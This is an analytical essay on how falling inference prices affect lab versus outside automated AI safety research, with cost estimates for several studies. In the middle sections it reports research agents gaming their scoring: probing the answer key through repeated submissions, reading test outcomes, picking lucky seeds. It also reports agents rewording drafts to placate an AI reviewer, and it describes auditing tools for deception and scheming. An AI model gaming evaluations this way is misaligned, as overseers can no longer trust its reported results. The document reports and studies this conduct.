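# Whether Cheaper Inference Narrows or Widens the Gap Between Lab and Outside Automated Safety Research

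## What is being compared: labs and outside groups

AI safety research means finding out whether AI systems behave as people intend and, when they don't, changing how developers train and supervise them. Until recently people did nearly all of this by hand, but in 2026 AI agents do a growing share. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser and a place to run code, to work through long tasks largely on its own. Agents run safety experiments, write up methods and question other models. Every word they read or write costs money, and that cost has been falling fast.

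Labs and outside groups do not benefit from cheaper inference in the same way. The labs are the few companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models, and they use these models in their own research. Many people also do safety research at nonprofits, universities and public institutes, but they pay to use the labs' models. Funders and policymakers therefore have to ask whether cheaper AI work brings these outside groups closer to the labs or leaves them further behind.

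### Agents that experiment and agents that audit

*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), from Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, is a clear early case of agents doing experiments. It tested how well a strong model can learn from a weaker teacher, as a stand-in for humans supervising systems smarter than themselves. The researchers gave each of nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a sandbox for running code, a shared forum, storage for its programs and a server that scored any method it submitted. Each copy also got a different vague hint about where to begin, such as trying interpretability tools or reweighting the training data, but no further plan. The copies proposed ideas, ran the experiments, analysed the results and posted findings for the others to build on. They recovered 97% of the performance gap, against 23% for two human researchers, though their best method gave no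 significant gain on a production model.

Such agents are called automated researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had them follow a stricter procedure and work on more problems. These were ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each failure, four agents first survey the literature. Five automated researchers then work in parallel. Each picks a method, writes a short paper on it before seeing any results, and submits its code to a monitoring agent that looks for shortcuts such as training on the test questions. Once the monitor approves, the researcher trains a small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate evaluator scores the outcome and posts it to a leaderboard, and the cycle repeats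 for up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs.

Both studies chose problems where progress could be scored, and Anthropic said that most alignment problems cannot be scored so easily. So far, then, the evidence that agents can do safety research is mostly about the part that can be measured. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sketches a more ambitious programme, in which many copies of the current model work with people to figure out how to align the next one, then estimate the probability that it is not scheming (secretly working against its developers). The plan depends on the helper being only slightly less capable than the model it helps to align. An outside group whose helper is a generation old would start with a wider capability gap.

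The other kind of work is auditing, in which an agent probes another model for misbehaviour and reports what it finds. The best-known auditing tool is probably Petri, which Anthropic released as open source in October 2025. A researcher writes a "seed instruction" in plain English, for example to find out whether a model will report its employer's wrongdoing. An auditor model plans the test, plays the user, invents tools and their results, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. The model under test, called the target, gets what should look like an ordinary assignment. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it for traits such as deception. In the whistleblowing tests, the auditor placed targets in fictional companies with evidence of misconduct buried in the files. Some targets tried to report the company even when the supposed misconduct was putting sugar in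 candy.

Audits use a lot of text. In the tests for Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), the team ran 181 seed instructions on each target with two different auditors, producing 362 conversations per target. Three judges scored each conversation, for a total of 1,086 rounds of judging per target. Another model checked the auditor at each turn and triggered a rewrite whenever the scene looked unrealistic.

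Anyone can use Petri, so it gives neither labs nor outside groups an advantage. Anthropic has used it on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses it too. In May 2026, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Chen and colleagues have also published their code. Labs and outside groups differ in which models they can run through the software, how much they can run, and at what price.

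### How people count and pay for model use

Language models read and write text in tokens, short pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. Developers measure and bill model use by the token.

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. An automated researcher's thinking, reading and coding are all inference. The experiments it launches need additional computing time, such as the half hour of training in the procedure above.

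The list price is what a developer charges the public per million tokens through its interface, or API. The running cost is what the developer spends to produce another million tokens from the same model on its own machines. A lab pays the running cost when its own staff use its model, while an outside researcher pays the list price.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set during training, anyone can download, run and retrain. The small models that Chen and colleagues' agents worked on, such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3.5-2B, are open-weight.

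A helpful-only model is a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Public versions have safeguards, which are refusal training and classifiers that block some requests. Safety researchers often want the helpful-only version because refusals can hide what a model can do.

### Using a model and studying it

Cleo Nardo lists the outside groups in *Model access for third-parties*, a July 2026 post on an online forum for AI safety research. The list includes METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, which evaluate the risks of new models, and Redwood Research and FAR.AI, which develop safety techniques for labs to adopt. It also includes university groups and theorists working on alignment. Because it adds grantmakers, forecasters and people working on cyber-defence, the list is wider than safety research in the strict sense. It leaves out the general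 public and the staff of labs that have fallen behind the leader.

These groups need models for two reasons, and the word "access" is often used for both without distinguishing them. They may want to use a model as a worker that reads papers, writes code and runs experiments, or they may want to study the model's own behaviour. A reader who replied to Nardo's post made this distinction and thought the two needs were about equally important.

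An outside team may be able to use the worker model but lack access to the model being studied. In the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, the worker was Claude Opus 4.8, which anyone can pay to use through the API, and the models being studied were small and open-weight. An outside team with a modest grant could repeat these experiments. In another part of the project, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix alignment failures in an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8, saved before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. No outside team could have done this at any price, because Anthropic sells access to the finished model but not the checkpoint. Sonnet 5 was the weaker and presumably cheaper of the two models, and its price hardly mattered.

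Outside groups sometimes get access to unreleased models. For example, OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards so that METR could evaluate it before release. But as far as Nardo knows, the evaluators who handle unreleased models cannot use the labs' best models to speed up their own research.

Earlier writing on access dealt almost entirely with studying models. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published papers and interviewed researchers to learn what they needed from closed models. They sorted access into five types: sampling (sending prompts and reading replies), fine-tuning (training the model further), inspecting the model's internals, modifying those internals, and getting background information such as the training data. Researchers said they had dropped whole lines of work for lack of a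 suitable model, especially work on behaviour that only the largest models show. Sampling was enough for many evaluations of the time, but interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, needed far more access. Bucknall and Trager proposed a special "research API" with fine-tuning, stable versions and families of related models.

A year later, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, turned this into a question of governance about which groups should get which kind of access to which parts of a model. They warned that a developer cannot take back weights it has published, but that one that grants too little access may delay safety research while the models are still fairly harmless to study. There was little reason for either paper to cover what researchers spend on tokens, a question that became pressing once the models began to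 do the research.

### Five sources of a gap

The model access gap is Nardo's term for the difference between what lab employees and outsiders can use. Nardo names five mechanisms that could produce it, in decreasing order of expected severity.

1. Non-release. The lab never sells its best model, or gives it only to chosen partners. In June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for its restricted model Mythos Preview, and more than 200 companies and governments had it. Nardo's point is that Anthropic picked partners for the critical software they run, so a safety nonprofit with perfect security would still not have qualified.
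2. Release lag. The lab sells the model eventually, but its staff have it first. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, a post from November 2026, put Anthropic's average internal lead between February and September at about five points on a capability index. Nardo expects a delay of fixed length to hurt more as progress speeds up.
3. Safeguards. The public version refuses or blocks work that the internal version would do. Nardo expected this to matter little, and several researchers who replied to the post disagreed from experience.
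4. Cost and rate limits. Outsiders can buy the model but cannot afford to run it as heavily as insiders do, or they hit a rate limit, a cap on how many requests or tokens a customer may use in a given time.
5. Elicitation. Lab staff can fine-tune the model or build special software around it to get its best performance on their own tasks, and outsiders often cannot.

The order is one person's forecast, and Nardo had in mind using models as workers. The order would be different for studying models. Fine-tuning comes last because a model that a lab has tuned for coding and research will probably work well for an outside coder too. But a researcher who wants to see how a model changes under further training has no such substitute, and Bucknall and Trager found some form of fine-tuning essential to at least some worthwhile projects in each of alignment, evaluation and robustness.

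Even so, the list is a reason to doubt that falling prices will settle the matter, since price is only part of its fourth item. Cheaper tokens don't give outsiders access to models that are not for sale, shorten delays or lift rate limits. Nardo is not very worried about cost itself. If labs sold their best internal models to outsiders without a markup, Nardo thinks philanthropists could probably cover the bill, even if it ran to billions of dollars.

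### Two teams of five

Suppose five researchers at a nonprofit have $100,000 a year to spend on inference, or $20,000 each. The figure is an assumption, but a mid-sized grant could cover it. Chen and colleagues put the inference for one of their agents at roughly $4 an hour, so $100,000 would buy about 25,000 agent-hours, or slightly less than three agents running continuously all year. Suppose also that five equally skilled researchers at a lab work on the same questions. They run their employer's models at running cost, in whatever version exists internally, and are limited by how much computing their managers allow rather than by an inference budget.

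The gap between lab and outside teams depends on three quantities. Cost per project is what each team, or its employer, pays for the inference used in one finished piece of research. Volume of use is how many tokens each researcher uses in a year. The volume ratio is the lab researcher's total divided by the outside researcher's, with both teams' tokens valued at list prices. Quality of model is what the best model available to each team can do on the task, after accounting for any refusals and delays.

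The quantities can move in opposite directions. If the list price falls by 90%, the nonprofit's $100,000 buys ten times as many tokens, and a project it could not afford before may become routine. But the lab's running cost has probably fallen as well. If it fell by the same factor and the lab kept spending the same amount, its researchers would also have ten times as many tokens, and the volume ratio would not change.

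People who expect the gap to narrow argue that small teams have always been short of labour, and that cheap inference now gives them, for a few dollars an hour, labour that only large labs could once afford. Those who expect it to widen argue that when models do the research, the advantage goes to whoever owns the models, gets the newest ones first and can run them without worrying about cost.

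## Work out what a project costs and what it returns

The $4 the nonprofit pays for each of its 25,000 agent-hours covers only inference. Agents that run experiments also train and test models on rented or owned graphics processors (GPUs). People have to set the problem and check the answer, and some attempts fail. Cheaper tokens help an outside group more when tokens are a larger share of its costs, and that share ranges from about a tenth in some projects to nearly everything in others.

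### The items on the bill

Take one attempt at a research question. Call the price of its tokens T, the price of its GPU time G, and the value of the hours people spend supervising and checking it H. Let p be the chance that an attempt produces a usable finding, so a team needs 1/p attempts on average to get one. Somebody also has to build a way of telling good results from bad ones, such as a benchmark, at a cost E that stays the same however many attempts follow. Then

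*cost per finding = E + (T + G + H) / p*

Suppose an attempt uses $1,000 of tokens, $250 of GPU time and two days of a researcher's time at $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid their human participants. The researcher's time comes to $2,400 and the whole attempt to $3,650. If token prices fall by 90%, the attempt still costs $2,750, about a quarter less. If one attempt in ten works, the team spends on average twenty days of researcher time per finding, regardless of token prices.

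T is hard to guess in advance because the amount of text in an hour of agent work varies widely. A single 19-day run of one of the largest tasks in MirrorCode, a software benchmark described in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), cost $2,600, or nearly $6 an hour. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave two Claude Opus 4.8 agents $3,000 of API credit each for six days, and the agents used $1,000 to $1,250, or $7 to $9 an hour. When the team repeated one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in a mode that runs several agents at once, it used the whole $3,000 in just over two days. At that rate, about $60 an hour, the nonprofit's budget covers fewer than 1,700 agent-hours.

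### What $18,000 bought in April

The clearest figure for a whole project's cost comes from the weak-teacher experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that it cost roughly $18,000 in computing and API calls. The nine agents worked a total of 800 agent-hours over five days, so each agent-hour cost about $22, more than five times the $4 for inference alone.

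The strong model in the experiment was Qwen3-4B-Base and the weak teacher was the much smaller Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. The task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. The team measured success as the "performance gap recovered":

*(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)*

Here "student" is the strong model's score after learning from the weak teacher, "teacher" is the weak model's score, and "ceiling" is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. A result of 0 means the student scored no better than its teacher, and 1 means it scored as well as it would have with correct answers.

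The two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods to reach 0.23, against the agents' 0.97. If the researchers worked eight-hour days and their time was worth $150 an hour, their effort cost $16,800 before any GPU time, so the agents scored about four times as high for roughly the same money. The comparison favors the agents, though, because they could invent new methods while the researchers were adjusting known ones, and because they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues concede that the unlimited submissions in effect made the test set a validation set, meaning data a researcher can tune against.

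The 0.97 did not fully carry over to new tasks. The team tested two of the agents' methods on judging whether solutions to maths and coding problems were correct, and allowed themselves to retune the settings but not change the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still about double the human-tuned baseline. The runner-up scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were poor for code.

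They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it had scored 0.78. The method estimates how often the weak teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, uses Bayes' rule to combine that with the strong model's own guess, and trains on the corrected answers. On Sonnet 4 it gained half a point, which was within the noise. The model's own guesses, taken from a single forced choice between A and B, were too weak to correct the teacher's answers. The team suspects a better way of asking would have helped. A single test of one method is limited evidence, but the $18,000 paid for a result on a small model and did not settle whether it would hold on a production model.

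The agents also cheated. On the maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the model to pick it, ignoring the teacher. On the coding problems, agents ran the code against tests and read off the result. Others worked out which model had written each solution and which models tended to be correct. Some trained many copies with different random seeds and used the luckiest copy to train the next round. Another trick was to change a single prediction, resubmit, and see whether the score went up, which reveals the right answer for that example. The team caught and disqualified these entries, but nobody had predicted any of the hacks. Capping submissions suppressed the hacks only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Catching and preventing cheating adds to H and E, and is not included in the $18,000.

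Wen and colleagues don't split the $18,000 between tokens and GPUs. If their agents used $4 of tokens an hour, as in the later study, inference cost $3,200, or 18% of the total, and training models cost nearly $15,000. This is a guess, because Opus 4.6 may have cost a different amount per hour, but METR's measurements on another task, described below, give it some support.

### Ten alignment failures in August

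Chen and colleagues published an hourly rate for inference but no total or breakdown, even in their appendices. Their set-up still allows a decent estimate. Five agents working for the full 48 hours make 240 agent-hours, which cost $960 at $4 an hour. A typical run produced about 160 methods, each with half an hour of training on one H200, a high-end Nvidia GPU. Those 80 GPU-hours cost $240, assuming an H200 rents for $3 an hour. The estimates below assume the same rate for other GPUs. The search for a fix to one alignment failure therefore cost perhaps $1,200, and the searches for all ten failures about $12,000. Scoring the methods and running the monitoring agents would add to that.

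For each failure, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The measure was the share of the distance to a perfect score that a method closed, combined across benchmarks so that a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero. The best methods closed 96% of the distance for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), 82% for deception and 26% for sycophancy. The number of methods tried didn't explain the difference, since the agents tried 44 for reward hacking and 221 for sycophancy.

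The fixes also made models worse at following instructions. Scores on a test of this ability fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. All ten still passed the required check on general abilities, which caught only large losses. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

The study's comparison with people needs careful interpretation. The team recruited 28 researchers with at least a year in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the failures. They contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea, so an idea cost at most $1,200 in wages. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents working for 6.4 hours use about $130 of inference.

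But the researchers wrote each idea down once and never saw a score, while the agents could try something, look at the result and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so some of it is luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero, which may reflect the difficulty of writing training recipes blind more than the researchers' ability. Chen and colleagues see the results as a reason to divide the work, with people building the benchmarks, agents searching for methods, and people refining what the agents find. They don't treat them as a direct comparison. A fair comparison would have given the researchers GPUs and a leaderboard too, and would have cost far more than $1,200 an idea.

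In a separate test of what human judgement adds when there is a score to improve, the team started 30 fresh runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and the two groups did about equally well. In the April study, vague hints had helped a good deal, because without them the agents all drifted towards similar ideas. In August, five different human ideas made the search more varied at the start, but the variety was gone within about 20 methods and the final results were no better.

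The cost rises quickly with the size of the model being fixed. Chen and colleagues also ran twelve agents for a week on Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters, and gave each agent its own eight H100 GPUs. The run used about 16,000 GPU-hours, which cost $48,000 at the same assumed rent, compared with roughly $8,000 for the agents' tokens. The agents found their best method 80 hours before the end, and none of the 112 later submissions beat it, so nearly half of the week's spending brought no further improvement.

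### Which parts an outside group could repeat

An outside group could run the August experiments on small open-weight models and nearly all of the April study. Wen and colleagues released their code, datasets and baselines, and each of their training runs took under two hours. Anyone who can get the GPUs could also repeat the week on the 72-billion-parameter model.

Outsiders could not repeat the tests closest to a deployed system. The Sonnet 4 trial required Anthropic's production training systems, and repairing the early Opus 4.8 checkpoint required access to it. That repair looks cheap, since Sonnet 5 tried a little over 50 solutions and the winning one used only about 2,400 training examples.

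### The price of an audit

Auditing is different because almost all of its cost is inference. Chen and colleagues used Petri with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge, and in one test they ran 100 short audits on each method. They give no price per audit, but one can estimate it from how the tool works.

The auditor rereads its instructions and the conversation so far before writing each message. If the instructions take 5,000 tokens, the auditor writes 1,000 tokens a turn and the target replies with 500, then in a three-turn audit the auditor reads about 20,000 tokens and writes 3,000. At $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, that costs about 10 cents. The judge reads the transcript and its own instructions once and writes a verdict, which costs another 4 cents at the same prices. An audit therefore costs about 15 cents and a hundred cost about $15, excluding the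 cost of running the target.

The cost per turn rises as an audit gets longer, because the auditor keeps rereading a growing conversation. Under the same assumptions, a 30-turn audit costs about $3, twenty times as much as one a tenth as long. If the target is also a paid model at the same prices, it adds a little over $2. An audit on the scale of Anthropic's Petri 2.0 tests, with 362 conversations and three judges for each, would then cost about $100 if the conversations were short and about $2,000 if they ran to 30 turns. Discounts for text a model has already read would lower the $2,000 considerably.

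Auditing a single model is cheap, but an automated search audits many. In the week-long run on the 72-billion-parameter model, the agents submitted 227 checkpoints, and a Petri audit of 548 conversations scored each one. If those audits were short and used Sonnet 4.6, they cost around $18,000, more than twice what the agents spent on thinking. The true cost could be much higher or lower because it depends heavily on the number of turns.

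People's time is still the expensive part. At $150 an hour, a researcher who spends ten minutes reading one transcript costs $25, more than the cost of a hundred short audits. A judge model saves money by reducing the number of transcripts people have to read, but the saving quickly disappears if the judge flags too many harmless ones.

### Research that has no score

Both Anthropic studies used scorable tasks, where someone had chosen the measure in advance and a program could compute it with little compute. In open-ended research, researchers also have to work out what would count as an answer, and no program can check whether the answer is any good. A lot of safety research is open-ended, including much of the work on whether a model is hiding its intentions.

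Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on this kind of work by giving them the main question from each of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors graded the agents' attempts as they would a conference submission. One question was about how language models take on personas and how far people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. Besides the API credit, the agents had GPU credits, a computer and access to the open web.

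The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, though they thought the agents' opening hypotheses were sensible. The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented GPUs and running hundreds of experiments. But they tested those hypotheses on small synthetic or hand-picked datasets, got weak results and dropped the hypotheses. Both had given up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and then kept adding caveats to narrower and narrower claims.

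These two agents each left more than half of their API credit unspent, so a lack of money did not hold them back. Over fifteen rounds of revision, their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later, but the agents responded by rewording their drafts. One outside AI reviewing tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent, by contrast, spent most of its credit trying out ideas and had little left to scale up the best one. A bigger budget might have helped it, but it could see its balance throughout and might have planned better.

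A few things weaken the result a little. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions their own way. Some of the core team have publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The sample was also very small and didn't include Anthropic's strongest model. Still, both rejections were clear-cut, and the run with a different model and different software failed in much the same ways.

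In this case, the agent's tokens cost a little over $1,000, and a proper review takes an expert days. Two days at $150 an hour is $2,400, so checking the paper cost more than writing it. Before the experiment, the median guess among a dozen of the team's collaborators was a 30% chance of a weak acceptance or better. Even if they had been right, a lab or a nonprofit would have paid for more than three such reviews, on average, to get one acceptable paper.

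Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked at a case in between, where a score exists but reaching it takes a new idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents had to come up with a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. In the paper's technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars of GPU time, the best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, got 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 got 2%. Kirgis and colleagues mention that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may explain part of its low result.

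Newer models haven't closed the gap in ordinary work either. In November 2026, as Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* describes, Epoch AI tried six models, including those two, on tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for an employee.

### When more inference buys more findings

Returns can run out even with a good score. METR (2026) tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality in the least time. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR had six models continue from a record set in March 2026 and gave each up to $10,000 to spend on tokens and GPUs combined over five days.

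After METR reran the results to remove lucky scores, Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster. The older models GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had produced no real improvement. METR interviewed two leading contestants and estimated that people need about 16 hours, which it prices at $2,500, for each 1% of improvement. At that rate, Opus 4.8's gain was worth about $3,750 of human work.

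METR compares people and agents using what it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which both would do equally well. The agent is better value only below that budget. The horizon ranged from $0 to $3,300 for these models, but it depends heavily on what human progress costs. For Opus 4.8, it would be $120 if 1% progress cost people only $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost $10,000.

An agent that beats a person on a small budget generally won't produce the same gain if it is run again. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. Once those are gone, a second run finds little, and an agent that starts from work others have already improved does even worse. Most of the models' improvements were adjustments to settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of their ideas but thought them less useful for other models than people's contributions.

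Failed attempts also take time and money. Both contestants said that most of their time went on ideas that didn't work, and one estimated about 20 hours of tinkering before a single record showed any promise. One told METR that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute, and each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records.

A better model can get further on the same task. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models on a related task, improving the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a network as it trains. Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the target, against 39.4% for Opus 4.8. Going by the published scores, Fable 5 had closed only about 41% after its first 24 hours and needed more than a week to double that. On a task like this, with a cheap and reliable score and many improvements left to find, a team that can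 afford to keep its agents running gets better results.

Other evidence suggests that the score is the limit. In the August study, the agents reached about 80% of their final result in the first quarter of a run, so a team on a tight budget could stop early and lose little. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places on the leaderboard for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in its data. A mid-ranked method delivered a 6.2-point improvement, compared with 6.6 for the winner. They tested only two kinds of failure, so the pattern may not hold generally.

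Three teams of eight agents worked on jailbreaks, and each team scored its methods on a single benchmark. They proposed 1,188 methods, trained 453 of them, and substantially raised their scores. On benchmarks the teams hadn't seen, the winning methods made almost no difference on average. More tokens would only have led to more overfitting, but a couple of extra benchmarks might have fixed the problem.

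Where the token bill is small, cheaper tokens do little. The table below puts together the estimates so far, leaving out human time.

| Project | Tokens | GPU time | Saving if tokens cost 90% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri audit of one model, 362 long conversations | $2,000 | none | 90% |
| One alignment failure, small model (Chen and colleagues) | $960 | $240 | 72% |
| Ten failures together, 72-billion-parameter model (Chen and colleagues) | $26,000 | $48,000 | 32% |
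| Weak-teacher study (Wen and colleagues) | $3,200 | $14,800 | 16% |
| One NanoGPT run (METR) | $1,000–3,000 | $7,000–9,000 | 9–27% |

The totals for the weak-teacher study and the NanoGPT run come from the researchers, as does METR's finding that experiments took 70–90% of the cost. The other figures are calculated from the researchers' set-ups. METR also thinks its agents ran experiments wastefully, so a more careful set-up would raise tokens' share of the cost.

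In the NanoGPT row, if tokens became ten times cheaper, the same $10,000 would buy only 1.1 to 1.4 times as much work. That is less than half of one doubling, and METR found that the newer models' gains grew by a similar amount each time spending doubled. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a companion piece to the Kirgis paper, adds that limits on computing or the need to collect real-world data could slow progress even after agents learn to do the parts of research they now fail at.

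The five-person nonprofit's budget pays for a lot of some kinds of work and very little of others. If each researcher can frame one new scorable problem a month, build the benchmarks, start the agents and check the results, the group can take on 60 problems a year. With small models, that work would cost about $58,000 in tokens and $14,000 in GPU time, and the remaining inference money would pay for about twenty full Petri audits. A lab team that framed problems at the same pace would get little more done with free tokens, because staff time would limit both teams.

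Three week-long runs on the larger, 72-billion-parameter model would take $79,000 of the nonprofit's inference budget and another $145,000 of GPU time, which it can't afford. The lab team can ask its employer for the machines, an advantage it would keep even if tokens were free.

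## Compare the developer's running cost with the retail price

Because its employer still pays the running cost, the lab team saves only the developer's markup on each token. The size of that saving depends on one ratio:

*m = running cost / list price*

If m is 0.3, tokens that the nonprofit buys for $1 cost the lab 30 cents to produce, so a dollar goes 1/m, or about 3.3, times as far inside the lab.

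Labs don't publish m, but investors follow a related figure, the inference margin, which is the share of token revenue left after paying for the computing that produced the tokens. If every customer paid the list price, m would equal one minus the margin. Many customers get discounts, so m is somewhat lower than that. For example, if the margin is 70% and customers pay 80% of the list price on average, m is 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24.

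### Where the running cost comes from

Most of the running cost is hardware. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion and its yearly operating expenses, which include electricity, at $0.9 billion. Even spread over ten years, the up-front cost is $3.8 billion a year, more than four times the operating expenses.

A developer pays for its chips whether or not they are busy, so its cost per token depends on how much work the chips do. 22V Research (2026), in a note for investors, assumes 60% utilisation (the share of chip capacity in use) for Anthropic, which makes the chip cost of each token about 1.7 times what it would be at full use. Batching means processing many customers' requests on the same chips at once. Larger batches lower the cost per token but make each customer wait longer for a reply. gu-log's *SemiAnalysis*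 (2026), a blog summary of an article by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, describes this trade-off as the main influence on margins.

List prices vary widely. In March 2026, *AI Models Are the New Rebar* (Dubach, 2026) put the price of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at $3 per million tokens read, and that of the open-weight Qwen 3.5-35B, which matched it on some benchmarks, at 10 cents. Developers charge more for tokens written, because models read a prompt all at once but write one token at a time. OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-mini costs $4.50 per million tokens written, and the AI blogger Goedecke says the stronger OpenAI and Anthropic models cost three to six times as much, or roughly $14 to $27.

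### How big the markup is

Goedecke estimates from GPU prices that a million tokens cost about $1 to produce. Dividing that by the $4.50 retail price gives an m of about 0.22. The estimate is rough because nobody outside the labs knows how big their models are, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek has claimed a similar margin, just over 80%, on its open-weight R1 model, which is priced at less than half as much as comparable American models.

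Company accounts put a firmer limit on m. SaaStr's *Have AI gross margins really turned the corner* puts Anthropic's 2024 gross margin at about −94%. The company spent nearly $2 on infrastructure for each dollar of revenue, so outside groups that bought Claude that year may have paid less than it cost to run. For 2025, Epoch AI used press reports to put Anthropic's inference spending at $2.7 billion on $4.5 billion of revenue, which makes m at most 0.6.

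The 2026 figures are lower still. Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent 48% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter and 58% in the third. Those totals include training new models, so serving customers can't have cost more. If half the computing went to customers, as 22V Research assumes, serving them cost 24 to 29 cents per dollar of revenue.

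The lowest estimate of m, about 0.15, comes from SemiAnalysis. Its analysts put Anthropic's inference margin at 85% when they discussed the company's share prospectus on October 27, 2026, according to a Chinese-language account by 许, *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*. That margin would mean that less than a third of Anthropic's second-quarter computing bill went on serving customers. SemiAnalysis used its own definition of the margin, and a stricter one might include costs that it leaves out.

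SaaStr reports that OpenAI's compute margin rose from about 35% in January 2024 to roughly 70% by October 2025, but Dubach puts its adjusted gross margin for 2025 at 33%. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates that OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference to earn $6 billion between August and December 2025, which is also a margin of about a third. The cost of serving ChatGPT's huge number of free users probably explains much of the difference. For a safety group that pays for every token, the 70% figure is likely the better guide to how far the price exceeds the running cost.

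The table applies three values of m to the nonprofit's $100,000.

| m | Where it comes from | Developer's cost for $100,000 of list-price tokens | How much further a dollar goes inside the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Anthropic in 2025 (Epoch AI) | $60,000 | 1.7 times |
| 0.3 | OpenAI in October 2025 (SaaStr) | $30,000 | 3.3 times |
| 0.15 | Anthropic in 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $15,000 | 6.7 times |

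The markup alone gives the lab 1.7 to 3.3 times as many tokens for the same money, and perhaps nearly seven times if SemiAnalysis is right. Since 2025, Anthropic's running costs have fallen faster than its prices, according to the blog of MindStudio, a software vendor. On price alone, the gap has therefore widened, even though tokens have also become cheaper for outside groups.

The markup applies only to tokens, though. At an m of 0.3, a lab would save about a quarter of the total cost of the week-long run on the 72-billion-parameter model, and about 12% of the total cost of the April weak-teacher study.

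### When chips are scarce

All this treats the lab's chips as if nobody else wanted them. When customers want more tokens than a lab can produce, the lab could have sold the tokens its researchers use. Suppose a fraction q of those tokens would otherwise have gone to paying customers. Producing a dollar's worth at list price costs the lab m in any case, and for the fraction q it also gives up the profit, which is 1 − m. So

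*internal cost = m + q × (1 − m)*

When m is 0.3, the internal cost is 30 cents if q is zero, 65 cents if q is a half, and the full dollar if q is one. So in a severe shortage the lab team has no price advantage, but it has priority, because its managers can put research ahead of customers.

Anthropic was short of chips in 2026. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of short-term computing, which Makhana Mornings notes cost significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. It would have had no reason to do that if it had idle machines. Its revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 to $1.72, and Sacra, which researches private companies, says Anthropic blamed this mainly on the short-term purchases. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, but Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was almost fifteen times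 what it had been a year earlier.

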